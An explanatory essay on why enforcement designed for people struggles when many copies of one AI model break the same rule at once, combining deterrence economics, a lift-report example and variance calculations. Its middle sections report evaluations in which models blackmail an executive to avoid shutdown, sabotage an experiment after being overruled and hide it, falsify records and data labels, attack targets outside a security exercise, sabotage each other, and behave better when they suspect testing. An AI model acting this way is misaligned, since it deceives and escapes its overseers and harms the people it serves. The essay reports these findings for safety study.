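# When Many Copies of One AI Model Break the Same Rule at Once

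## What enforcement against people takes for granted

Many copies of one AI model can break the same rule at the same time without any agreement between them. They all run on the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. A tendency to break a rule in some circumstance is therefore present in every copy and can appear wherever that circumstance arises. Police forces, courts and auditors developed to deal with people. Only a few people are about to offend at any one time, they differ from one another, and they mostly act on different days. Enforcement that works well against people may depend on these facts more than its designers had reason to notice.

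Suppose a firm runs 2,000 copies of a model to write inspection reports for lifts. Each report needs a figure for brake wear, and one morning the database that holds the figures goes down. Leaving the field blank would be honest, but the firm's software rejects any report with a blank field. The model has a tendency, which nobody noticed in testing, to make up a plausible figure in that situation. By noon, 1,500 reports contain an invented figure, although the copies have not communicated with each other. The firm's compliance office can investigate 20 reports a day, so investigating them all would take 75 working days.

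A *model* is a trained AI system, defined by its weights. A *copy* is one running instance of the model, with the same weights as the others but its own instructions, task and conversation. A *disposition* is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions have occurred yet. On Sunday, when every report was still honest, all 2,000 copies already had the disposition to invent figures. The *trigger condition* is the circumstance that brings out the disposition, here a missing figure combined with software that refuses blanks. A *violation* is an act that breaks a law or a rule set by those responsible for the system.

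The database failure was a *common cause*, one factor that produces many violations without the violators influencing each other. It made the violations *correlated*, meaning they tended to occur together, so anyone who found one invented figure that morning had good reason to expect more. Correlation need not be perfect. Copies with the same disposition can still face different tasks, and in 500 of the reports the copy left the field blank or found the true figure in an older file.

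### How punishment deters

The standard account of why punishment prevents offences comes from economics, and above all from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. Gary Becker treated crime as a choice like any other. A person offends if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. "Crime" in his usage covers every kind of violation, traffic and tax offences included. He wrote the expected utility of an offence as

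EU = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

where Y is the gain from the offence in money and satisfaction, p the probability of conviction, f the punishment converted into money, and U the value that the person puts on each outcome. For someone indifferent to risk the expression shrinks to Y − pf, the gain minus the probability of punishment times its severity. The legal scholar David Dana works through a small example in Dana (2001), in *Rethinking the Puzzle of Escalating Penalties for Repeat Offenders*: a driver who faces a $100 fine and puts the chance of detection at 10 per cent expects to lose $10, and will presumably break the rule if doing so is worth more than that.

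Dana points out that a driver who believes the risk is 10 per cent will act on that belief whether or not it is accurate. The social psychologist Tom Tyler (2024) adds that people revise their estimate of the risk after being sanctioned themselves, which he considers one reason the experience of punishment matters at all.

In theory, doubling the probability of punishment deters a risk-neutral person as much as doubling the fine. Real offenders seem to respond more to the probability, which in Becker's model implies that they prefer risk. Durlauf and Nagin also found very substantial evidence that certainty of punishment deters, but thought long mandatory sentences were hard to justify as a deterrent. Punishment becomes less certain when officials have more violations than they can handle, which weakens this deterrent.

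Becker then moved from individual offenders to totals. He granted that people differ in age, wealth, upbringing and previous offences, but used averages for simplicity. If O is the number of offences, the number that end in punishment is p times O, provided that there are "a fairly large number of independent offenses". With 1,000 independent offences a year and a 10 per cent chance of conviction for each, a court system can expect about 100 convictions a year, with the total falling between roughly 80 and 120 in nineteen years out of twenty, and can hire judges on that basis. If a single event can produce a large share of the year's offences and convictions, the average may still be right over many years, but it is a poor guide to how many judges the courts will need next week.

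### Six facts about people

Deterrence is one support of enforcement among several. Officials also rely on some plain facts about the population they deal with:

- Few people are disposed to offend at any one time. A supermarket with a thousand customers a day can manage with two guards because nearly all the customers intend to pay.
- People differ. If someone leaves a wallet on a café table, one customer pockets it and the next would have handed it in.
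- They act at separate times. A court can hear this week's drink-driving cases this week because the town's drivers did not all get drunk on the same evening.
- Removing one offender removes that person's offences. A burglar in prison breaks into no houses.
- Punishing one warns others. When inspectors close a restaurant over a dirty kitchen, the owner across the road starts scrubbing.
- Witnesses and officials do not share the offender's disposition. A bookkeeper who notices a manager's false expense claims can report them to an auditor who has no inclination to file false claims.

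Criminologists call the deterrent effect of punishment on the person punished *specific* deterrence, and its effect on everyone else *general* deterrence. *Using lessons from criminal justice research to improve conservation law enforcement research* applies the distinction to poaching and similar offences, and describes both kinds as depending on the authorities being able to detect and punish offenders, or at least on a belief that they can.

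None of the six assumptions holds perfectly. When a drug dealer goes to prison, another often takes over the corner. In *When Brute Force Fails*, a report for the US Department of Justice, the policy scholar Mark Kleiman (2005) reviewed the American record. The number of prisoners had risen from about 300,000 in the mid-1970s to more than two million. He accepted that this had reduced crime, partly by deterrence and partly by keeping offenders locked up, but thought the reduction was hardly in proportion to the increase in prisoners.

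Enforcement probably depends more on few people being willing to offend than on any sanction. Many people keep to a rule because they think it wrong to break it. Dana observes that compliance from fear costs a government far more than this kind of compliance, since it has to pay for police, inspectors and courts. Tyler goes further and considers other approaches at least as powerful as deterrence and less expensive.

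Enforcement against people relies on differences between them. Kleiman considered a perfectly rational offender without scruples, for whom every opportunity is alike. Such a person offends every time while the expected punishment is below the gain and never once it is above, so the violation rate drops from 100% to zero at a single point. If opportunities or offenders vary, the rate changes gradually. A city that cuts its patrols by a tenth will tempt only the people who were already close to offending, so violations rise gradually and officials have some time to respond.

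### Enforcement swamping

*Enforcement capacity* is the number of violations that officials can investigate and sanction in a given time. In Becker's model, an authority can keep the probability of conviction steady as offences increase by spending more. If it cannot afford to, violations rise beyond capacity and each violator's chance of a sanction falls, which Kleiman called *enforcement swamping*.

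His illustration is a car park. Every day 1,000 commuters choose between a legal space for $10 and an illegal one in an area meant for shoppers, where the fine is $30. A single ticket-writer can issue at most 100 tickets a day. The commuters have no conscience about parking and simply want to pay as little as possible. Their best choice then depends on how many others park illegally:

| Illegal parkers | Chance of a ticket | Expected fine | Cheaper choice |
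|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | $3 | Illegal |
| 500 | 20% | $6 | Illegal |
| 300 | 33% | $10 | Equal |
| 200 | 50% | $15 | Legal |
| 100 or fewer | 100% | $30 | Legal |

If everyone parks illegally, nobody has a reason to stop, and if everyone parks legally, the first person to try the shoppers' area is sure of a ticket. Game theorists call both states Nash equilibria, because no one can do better by changing only their own choice. The tipping point between them is 300 illegal parkers. A few more violators lower the risk of a ticket, which attracts others and lowers the risk further. A few fewer have the opposite effect. The same commuters with the same ticket-writer can therefore end up in either state.

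An authority stuck in the bad state can escape it by adding staff temporarily. Four ticket-writers would raise the risk of a ticket to 40 per cent and the expected fine to $12, enough to make legal parking the cheaper choice, and three of them could leave once drivers had changed their habits. Even a single ticket-writer could succeed by starting at the front of the area every day. The 100 cars closest to the front would be certain to get a ticket, so their owners would stop parking illegally, and the cars in the rows behind would then be certain to get one.

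Kleiman and Beau Kilmer turned the idea into a formal model in 2009. Their result depends on offenders being "sufficiently deterrable", according to the abstract in Computational Legal Studies' *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009). Kleiman explained the logic with a two-player game in a Volokh Conspiracy blog post, *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*. Al and Bob each face a rule that costs $10 to obey and carries a $15 penalty. Both are rational, indifferent to risk and free of scruples, and each knows this about the other. The enforcer can punish only one violation per round, and Al moves first.

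If both violate, each has an even chance of the penalty and expects to lose $7.50, which is less than the cost of obeying. Al can work out that Bob will violate if he does, so both violate. Every round ends with two violations and one sanction. Now the enforcer announces that if both violate, Al will be the one to pay. Al obeys, because violating would cost him $15 for certain. Bob would then be certain to pay if he violated, so he obeys too. Violations and sanctions both drop to zero with no increase in enforcement capacity, and in theory the enforcer can extend the order of priority to any number of players.

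Kleiman and Kilmer also ran simulations. The passage from Kleiman's later book that accompanies samil's *Crime - punishment simulator* gives the rules of one such simulation, with people on probation in place of Al and Bob. An officer can punish at most eight violators a week. Each probationer starts with a different, randomly set probability of violating, which rises after every unpunished violation and falls after every sanction. Probationers learn from what happens to them, without needing to calculate anything.

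After the extra ticket-writers leave the car park, all 1,000 commuters could still overwhelm the system if they agreed to park illegally on the same day. Kleiman set this danger aside in a parenthesis, on the ground that they would test the new regime separately unless they met or conspired. That is reasonable for commuters, but it leaves out events that affect them all at once. If the payment machine in the legal car park broke down one morning, a thousand people would face the same problem at eight o'clock.

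### When people violate together

Something like that happened in New York on 13 July 1977, when the power went out for more than 24 hours. According to PBS, looters hit more than 1,600 businesses. The darkness was a common cause in the strict sense, since it changed every potential looter's prospects at once.

The arrest figures vary by source. A 1978 study of the blackout's effects, which the US energy regulator put online (FERC, 2020), lists 2,931 arrests by the city police, against about 600 on a normal day. *Arrests in Blackout Dwarf 60s Riots* (Raab, 1977), a newspaper report from the week of the blackout, gives 3,777 in the first 24 hours, and EBSCO's *New York City blackout of 1977* gives more than 4,000. By these counts, the police made roughly five to seven times their usual number of arrests. The criminal court docketed 4,694 cases between 14 and 19 July and had to add sessions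 to hear them.

The blackout also cut enforcement capacity just as violations rose. Criminal records and fingerprints could not reach the court from the state capital. According to Raab, about 8,000 officers were on the streets in the early hours, while as many as 10,000 off-duty police did not come in because they had not heard the order or chose to ignore it. Some of them were angry with the mayor, and one said the city could burn. Their shared grievance kept them from helping to stop the looting, though they did not loot themselves, so this is a milder case of the sixth fact on the list not holding. The 1978 study made the related point that police can enforce rules most people accept, with at least the public's tacit support, but have to fall back on force when that support lapses.

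The number of looters is much less certain than the number of arrests. EBSCO gives only "untold thousands" for those who escaped. Even a generous guess makes the looters a small minority of residents. If ten escaped for every one of the 4,000 arrested, there were 44,000 looters in a city of about seven million, or about six in every thousand residents. For one resident in a hundred to have looted, more than sixteen would have had to escape for each one arrested.

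The same blackout affected millions of people, and most of them stole nothing. They differed in need, nerve, conscience and how close they lived to shops that looters might target. Wohlenberg (1982) found in *Geography of Civility Revisited* that the number of poor residents accounted for about half of the variation in looted stores between parts of the city. The 1978 study described looters of every age and income. Both findings can be true if poverty made looting more likely but did not determine who looted. Wohlenberg also warns that the people arrested were not a representative sample of the looters. Time and place made a difference as well. In the suburbs of Westchester County, where the power came back early the next morning, the police made 20 arrests. During the blackout of November 1965, according to PBS, New Yorkers directed traffic and shared candles.

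Darkness does not seem to have been the whole explanation even in 1977. According to EBSCO, looting in some districts became more widespread after sunrise. By then people could see open shops and overstretched police, and from Kleiman's feedback we would expect more of them to join in. Anger or imitation would also fit the pattern, and we cannot separate these influences using arrest totals.

In Kleiman's account, the load on enforcement grows as people respond to a falling risk of punishment. The commuter notices that few cars have tickets, the probationer gets away with one violation and tries another, and Al violates because he can predict what Bob will do. An official who acts early can interrupt this process, and usually has time to because people differ. The 1,500 copies that invented brake figures did not go through this process. If copies of a real model are as alike as those in the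 example, a trigger condition that reaches them all on the same morning can push violations past enforcement capacity before any copy has observed a risk, a sanction or another copy.

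## Establish what the copies share and how strongly it governs them

In the example, the 2,000 lift-inspection copies are alike by assumption. With a real model, an official has to find out what the copies share and how much of their behaviour follows from it. Besides the weights, they may share instructions, tools or memory, each of which can cause a different set of violations to occur at the same time.

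### One set of weights

A developer trains a language model by adjusting a single set of numbers called weights, of which a large model has many billions. At each step, a program compares the model's output with a target, or scores it, and changes the weights slightly to make preferred outputs more likely. If the scoring gives credit for a completed form but none for an honest blank, training will make the model more likely to invent figures, whether or not anyone intended that.

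A model's finished weights are a file. An operator makes more copies by loading the file onto more machines, and one machine can use the same loaded weights for many conversations at once, so a disposition in the weights is present in every copy. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls easy duplication a fundamental fact about software-based AI, because it spreads an enormous training cost over millions of instances. Replacing the file changes all of those instances, so an update can remove a disposition everywhere, or introduce a new one, without any copy having learned anything from its own work.

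Copies of one model are more alike than people who grew up or trained together. If one copy invents a brake figure, an investigator has a good idea of what any other copy would do with the same input, because the same calculation would produce its answer. Graduates of one police academy sat through the same lecture on bribery, but each has a separate brain that went on learning from experiences the others did not have, so a bribe taken by one gives an investigator only some reason to look at the rest of the class.

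### Where the argument comes from

The worry that many AI systems might fail together predates most of the evidence about copies. *What failure looks like*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), described a "correlated automation failure" from which people could not recover. In this scenario, AI systems that seek influence behave well while good behaviour serves them. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes a few of them to fail. Their failures worsen the disruption and push more systems into situations unlike their training, where they fail too.

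These failures happen together because one shock spreads and because the systems' incentives have changed. The systems in this scenario don't need identical weights and could come from twenty different developers, so the scenario resembles the spread of illegal parking in Kleiman's example more than the 1,500 invented brake figures. Christiano came a little closer to the problem of copies in an interview with Daniel Filan, where he compared misaligned AI to having ten bad employees for every human. He was concerned with how far such systems would outnumber people and how much of the work they would be doing.

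Anwar and colleagues made a version of the argument in 2024 for systems built on the same language model. Hammond and colleagues listed it in their classification of risks from networks of AI systems, under "Homogeneity and Correlated Failures". Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, stated it most directly in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). It wrote that only three things distinguish one AI agent from another: the model, the software around it and its context, meaning everything in its input. Where these are the same or similar, many agents are likely to make the same bad decision. Anthropic could support this with experiments on its own models.

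### Degrees of sameness

"The same AI" can mean several things. The blog post *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* distinguishes these meanings, mainly to help people think about collusion, but the distinctions also help predict which violations will coincide. The table adapts them to enforcement.

| What the copies share | Example | Violations likely to coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Identical weights | All copies of one model, at every firm that uses it | Those that follow from the model's general habits, wherever the trigger condition arises |
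| A base model only | One version adjusted for legal work, another for medicine | Those that date from the common training and survived the later adjustments |
| Instructions | All copies at one firm, with one standing prompt | Those that a sentence in the prompt invites or fails to rule out |
| Tools and surroundings | Copies that depend on one database | Those that begin when the database fails, often within the same hour |
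| Memory | Copies that read and write one set of notes | Those that follow from a false or harmful note |

A base model is the product of the first and longest phase of training. Developers then fine-tune it, adjusting its weights for particular uses, so two versions can share most of their training and still have different weights. According to the blog post, scheming, in which a model pretends to comply while pursuing other aims, is more correlated between models with a common training history. The post doesn't measure this correlation, so an official who knows only that two versions have the same base should test both.

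Copies with identical weights may still behave differently in different roles. The post considers a model that a developer trains one way to write code and another way to criticise it. If the model can tell which job it has, its copies may behave like two groups with different habits. Testing the copies that write inspection reports would then give only weak evidence about the copies that check those reports.

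Shared surroundings can lead copies to break rules around the same time. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited bandwidth and had no other means of coordinating. They set up programs that asked for access 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. One agent behaving this way would have been a nuisance, but because they all responded to the shortage in the same way, hardly any of them could get work done.

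Shared memory works more slowly, since a copy has to write something before the others can read it. Suppose one inspection copy records in the common notes that 4 millimetres of brake wear is always an acceptable entry. Copies that had been working honestly may start using that figure, including copies whose database never failed.

### What keeps copies apart

Copies of one model still behave differently, mostly because their contexts differ. One copy is writing about a hotel lift with a complete service history, while another is writing about a hospital lift with an empty one. Only the second has met the trigger condition, so only it shows what both would be inclined to do in that situation.

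Copies with identical input can still act differently by chance. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The drawn token becomes part of the input for the next step, so one early difference can lead to a completely different report. Operators can also set the software to always take the most probable token. Copies with identical input would then act identically except for small discrepancies that the hardware can introduce.

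Suppose a model invents a figure in 10% of cases when the database is down, and 1,000 copies meet this condition with equivalent inputs. About 100 will break the rule and 900 will not. Every copy had the same 10% chance of breaking it, so the 100 are no worse than the 900, although a similar split among people might mean that some were bad and others good.

If an operator shuts down the 100 copies that violated the rule and the database fails again, the remaining 900 can be expected to produce about 90 new violations. In a group of 1,000 people with 100 habitual offenders, removing those 100 would leave nobody to offend the second time. If the operator shuts down no copies and the database fails on 20 mornings, about 880 of the 1,000 copies will have violated the rule at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88), whereas the same 100 people would account for every offence in the human group.

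A measured rate of 10% may also arise because 100 copies are always assigned lifts with no older file to consult and always invent a figure, while the other 900 never need to. The results would look the same if those 100 copies were simply more prone to inventing figures. An official can distinguish the two cases by swapping tasks between the groups. If the violations move with the lifts that have no older file, the context caused them, and any copy given those lifts would have done the same.

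### Running one model many times

Because all copies have the same weights, an official can learn how often they break the rule by repeatedly starting the model in the same situation and counting the violations, without examining each copy. No one can do this with a human employee, who would remember the first attempt.

A well-known early example is *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues. Each model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and the researchers counted how often it used the affair to blackmail the executive. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. These models are old, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing this behaviour in its own models.

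The follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), tested newer models in other situations. In one, a model working as a research agent in an AI laboratory has objected to an experiment, but the project leader has decided to go ahead. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models, while another AI system simulated the environment and a further model classified the transcripts. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment without permission in 19 of its 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them.

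Larger counts come from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the model, which includes tests by two outside groups. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave Astra hard security exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to be on by accident, and counted attacks on targets outside the exercise. Apollo Research counted how often a model falsified data labels in a simulated research task.

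| Situation | Model | Runs | Violations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised interference with an experiment | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 19 | Lynch and colleagues |
| Same | Grok 4.3 | 20 | 3 | Lynch and colleagues |
| Tampering with records to hide a founder's fraud | DeepSeek V4 | 20 | 20 | Lynch and colleagues |
| Same | GPT-5.5 | 20 | 13 | Lynch and colleagues |
| Attacks outside a security exercise | GPT-6 Astra | 499 | 60 | OpenAI |
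| Falsifying data labels | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 36 | OpenAI |
| Same | GPT-6 Astra | 10,000 | 17 | OpenAI |

Twenty runs can show that a violation recurs, but they give only a rough estimate of its rate. Gemini made hidden interventions in 11 of 20 runs, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 74%. A model with no violations in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 16%, or about 320 violations across 2,000 copies. Lynch and colleagues also searched for scenarios that would produce bad behaviour, and they refined the laboratory scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Their rates therefore describe behaviour in an unfavourable situation and are not a ranking of models.

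The violations took different forms. Gemini edited configuration files in some runs, rewrote production code in others, and sometimes replaced the experiment's key data with zeros or made up the expected results. A search for only one of these methods would have missed many of the other cases. GPT-5.5 varied even more in the fraud scenario, where a founder is closing a company and wants to conceal a payment to himself. In one run it removed the payment from the records, in another it refused to send investors a misleading notice, and in a third it warned them without the founder's knowledge. The AI system playing the founder could also act differently from run to run, so some of this variation may not have come from chance in GPT-5.5's own outputs.

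The wording of the instructions can greatly change how often copies break a rule. In UK AISI's tests, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions left open whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Apollo found 17 falsifications in 10,000 runs, but none in 20,000 when the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do.

Lynch and colleagues isolated this effect most cleanly in a task that required a single reply. A model had to label transcripts in which another model refused its operator's instructions, so "non-compliant" was always the correct label. The prompt included one sentence about how a developer would use the labels. When Claude Opus 4.8 was told that non-compliant transcripts would serve as examples of what to train away, it gave the wrong label in 67 of 90 calls. When it was told this about compliant transcripts,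 it gave the wrong label in 3 of 90. The researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to regard as morally right, and models from other developers mislabelled far less often. A firm that puts such a sentence into the standing prompt of 2,000 copies changes the rate of mislabelling for all of them at once.

The same weights can therefore produce very different violation rates under different conditions. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on extremely hard security problems with a forbidden shortcut nearby. At the highest reasoning setting, with production safeguards off, the model made a substantial attack on the shortcut 55.4% of the time. The company also had Sol redo the last turn of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and found serious misbehaviour in 73 of them, or 0.135%. The two tests count different acts, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, someone who knew only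 the second figure would expect far too few violations on a day when every copy met a problem like those in the first test.

An update can change the rates just as sharply. Astra made no attacks in the forbidden-shortcut test and seriously misbehaved in 34 cases across the 54,218 tasks. OpenAI cautions that the zero on the shortcut test does not show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere, and UK AISI's 60 attacks support that caution.

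If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, repeating the test won't correct for this. All the model's copies also share the tendency, so the ten-thousandth run is as misleading as the first. Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning at the highest reasoning setting mentioned the possibility of a test in 50.6% of samples. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

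### Forecasting rare violations

Some dispositions are so weak that a test of ordinary size will probably miss them. Suppose a model breaks a rule once in 10,000 uses. A developer who tests it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no violations. With a million uses a day, the model will break the rule about 100 times a day.

A method for this problem comes from Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They start from the *elicitation probability* of a query, which is the probability that one output to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. If the queries have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance of at least one such output is

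1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

A query that has never produced the behaviour can still have some probability of producing it. Researchers can estimate that probability by sampling many outputs or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to particular words. Most of the risk often comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that these highest probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, so researchers can use a small sample to estimate how likely the worst query in a much larger one is to produce the behaviour.

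A made-up example shows the regularity. If the elicitation probability is written as 10⁻ᵏ, a smaller k means a more dangerous query. In this example, k is 4 for the query at the edge of the worst hundredth and 3 for the one at the edge of the worst thousandth, so a tenfold step reduces k by a quarter. The method assumes that each further tenfold step also reduces k by a quarter, first to 2.25 and then to about 1.69. The worst query in 100,000 should therefore have an elicitation probability of roughly 2%, compared with 0.1% for the worst in 1,000. In practice, the researchers fit a line through the ten highest values in their sample.

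The researchers tested the forecasts on Claude models from 2024. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological instructions came within a factor of ten of the true value. A second experiment more closely resembles a firm deploying many copies. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a job, covering fields such as sales and medicine. They then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose between two actions in various scenarios, where the bad choice would, for example, increase the model's power or keep it from going offline. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice under any one prompt were off by 0.05 on average. In the harder cases, where no prompt in the sample had made the bad choice more likely than not, the average error was 0.14.

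For enforcement, the method is most useful for finding trigger conditions. A developer can use it to learn that some system prompt among the next 100,000 will probably trigger a violation that no test has shown, but it does not predict how many copies will have that prompt. If a firm gives the 2% prompt from the made-up case to 10,000 copies, it should expect about 200 violations each time they all do the task.

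The forecasts also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users or circumstances change. The database failure in the lift example is such a change, because a sample of reports from ordinary mornings would contain no missing figures. An official would have to create the failure in a test to learn how the copies respond.

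### Copies that work against each other

Anthropic found that copies made similar choices even when they were free to choose differently. In an early version of an experiment on building a computer game, 18 of the 30 agents that started at the same time gave their branch of the project the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In an iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the others but all do worse if everyone does, the agents settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment.

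Other results from the same study seem to conflict with this. When 45 agents with an identical prompt searched for security flaws and could talk on a shared forum, they came to specialise in different kinds of flaw. Copies can thus come to behave differently as their contexts fill with different experiences. The time when copies start work may therefore deserve particular attention from officials, because the copies' contexts are most alike then.

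The strongest counter-evidence is an experiment in which copies sabotaged each other. Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model one piece of software and told each to translate it into a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. Over four hours, in 120 episodes per model, copies of every model tested began to treat the others as deliberate obstacles and sabotage them. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down each other's processes, and disguised harmful code as another copy's work.

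The three copies had the same weights but did not act as a united group. Each pursued the goals in its own instructions, and those goals conflicted. They also had the same software around them and faced the same kind of obstacle, and they responded with the same kind of violation. All three were ready to attack, and their differing instructions determined whom each one attacked.

Some copies gave up the conflict while a rival took control. With the newer model Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Even the ability to make peace seems to vary more between models than between copies of one model.

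Such rivalry can't be relied on to enforce rules, because the copies interfered with each other to finish their own tasks and broke rules to do it. Copies also don't seem to object when they break the same rule together. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* noted no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the others.

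Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. But it also expects agents facing the same situation to behave much more alike than people would. A firm that gives 2,000 copies the same prompt, the same database and the same kind of report to write has removed most of the differences that might have kept them from breaking the same rule at the same time.

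## Calculate the load on enforcement

Repeated runs show how often a model breaks a rule in a given situation. An enforcement office's ability to cope also depends on when the violations happen. An office with plenty of staff for a year's cases can still fail if most of them arrive on the same morning.

### Two fleets with the same average

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of one model, which together commit an average of 10 violations a day. An enforcement office can investigate and sanction 50 cases a day, so it seems to have five times the capacity it needs.

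If the copies break the rule independently, each with a probability of 0.001 per day, the daily number of violations has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of √(10,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 3.2. On most days there are between 4 and 16 violations, and on about one day in 600 there are more than 20. The chance of more than 50, which would exceed capacity, is below one in a billion billion.

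Suppose the violations have a common cause. On 1 day in 100, a trigger condition reaches every copy, and 10% of them break the rule. On all other days none do. The average is still 10 violations a day, but a bad day brings about 1,000 cases, which is 20 days' work for the office. The standard deviation of the daily count is about 100. The chance of at least one bad day in a year is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 97%, and the company should expect three or four bad days a year.

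Both fleets average 3,650 violations a year over many years, and the office can handle 18,250 a year. Someone who saw only those two numbers would approve the same staffing for both.

### Where the extra spread comes from

Give each copy a score of 1 if it violates on a given day and 0 if it does not. If the probability of a violation is p, the variance of that score (the square of its standard deviation) is p(1 − p). The variance of the total for N copies is the sum of the N separate variances, plus a covariance for each ordered pair of different copies. There are N(N − 1) such pairs. Each contributes ρp(1 − p), where ρ is the *correlation coefficient*: 0 if two copies' violations are independent and 1 if they always coincide. Adding these up gives

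variance of the total = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

In the common-cause case, the probability that any two copies both break the rule on a given day is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.0001. If they were independent, the probability would be 0.001 × 0.001, or 0.000001. The difference, 0.000099, is their covariance, and dividing it by p(1 − p) gives a ρ of about 0.1. The copies' individual variances add up to about 10, and the covariance between copies adds about 9,900. The standard deviation is the square root of the total, or about 100.

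If the trigger condition occurs on a fraction t of days, and a share q of the copies break the rule on those days, the same steps give ρ = q(1 − t)/(1 − tq). When the trigger is rare, ρ is very nearly q, so an official can estimate ρ without knowing exactly how often the condition occurs, by running the model repeatedly under that condition and measuring the share of runs that break the rule.

In the example, the violations are correlated only because one day in 100 differs from the rest. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) makes the equivalent point about copies of a model that answer the same test questions. There, ρ measures how much the questions differ in difficulty, and it can be high even if the copies never communicate.

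Statisticians call the bracket in the formula the design effect, a term that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies to panels of AI judges. In a large fleet, the design effect can be large even when ρ is tiny. With 10,000 copies, a ρ of 0.001 multiplies the variance by about 11. An investigator who compared copies two at a time would probably never notice a correlation that weak.

### Why more copies do not average the risk away

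An insurer with many customers can predict what share of them will claim, because one household's fire is usually independent of another's. The same reasoning would make a large fleet of copies more predictable than a small one. Dividing the total by N gives the share of copies that violate, and the variance of that share is

p(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

This variance shrinks towards zero as N grows if ρ is zero, but it never falls below ρp(1 − p) if ρ is positive. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows this lower bound for AI agents that vote on an answer.

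The *effective number* expresses the same limit in a more intuitive way. It is the number of independent actors whose average would vary as much as the average of the correlated group. For n independent actors the variance of the average is p(1 − p)/n, and setting this equal to the expression above gives

n = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

In the example, 10,000 copies vary like about ten independent actors. The effective number is 9.3 for a hundred copies and 10.1 for a million, and it can never exceed 1/ρ.

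If ten people each controlled 1,000 copies, and each person made all of their copies break the rule on one day in 1,000, together they would produce 1,000 violations on about one day in 100, much as the trigger condition does.

Suppose the company grows to a million copies and the office's capacity grows with it, to 5,000 cases a day. A bad day now brings 100,000 cases, which is still 20 days' work. If the copies were independent, the office could save money by cutting its capacity to 1,200 cases a day, because violations would average 1,000 a day with a standard deviation of about 32 and would practically never exceed 1,200.

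### What capacity buys on a bad day

With 1,000 violations and room for 50, the office can handle at most 5% of them on the day they happen. Some cases lapse if nobody acts at once, as when an illegally parked car drives away. If all the cases in the example lapsed overnight, 95% of violations would go unpunished. The long-run share would also be 95%, because all of this fleet's violations happen on bad days. The same office could handle every violation by the independent fleet.

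By Becker's reasoning, if the probability of a sanction fell from 100% to 5%, the penalty would have to be 20 times as heavy to compensate. This assumes that the violator responds to penalties at all.

Many cases do not lapse so quickly. A false inspection report stays on file, and the office can work through all 1,000 in 20 days, so nobody escapes. But some of the lifts run for nearly three weeks on an invented brake figure. If the company deletes its records after a week, the office will reach 350 cases and lose the other 650. There is also a 17% chance of a second bad day before the office has cleared the cases from the first.

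| Capacity per day | Handled on the bad day | Days to clear it | Chance of another bad day before then | Average use of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 20 | 17% | 20% |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 9% | 10% |
| 250 | 25% | 4 | 3% | 4% |
| 1,100 | 100% | 1 | None | 0.9% |

Doubling capacity to 100 halves the delay, which may matter a great deal if records expire. But it still leaves 90% of the cases unhandled at the end of the day, and bad days are as frequent as before.

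The office needs room for about 1,100 cases to deal with nearly every bad day as it happens, because the number of cases on a bad day varies a little around 1,000. It would then pay for 110 places for every case it handled, compared with 5 now. If each place costs $80 a day, the cost per case rises from $400 to $8,800. The investigators would have nothing to do on 99 days out of 100.

Several companies could share a reserve of investigators to reduce this cost. This works if they need the investigators at different times. If they all run the same model and depend on the same database, they will all need them on the same day.

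### Common-cause models from engineering and finance

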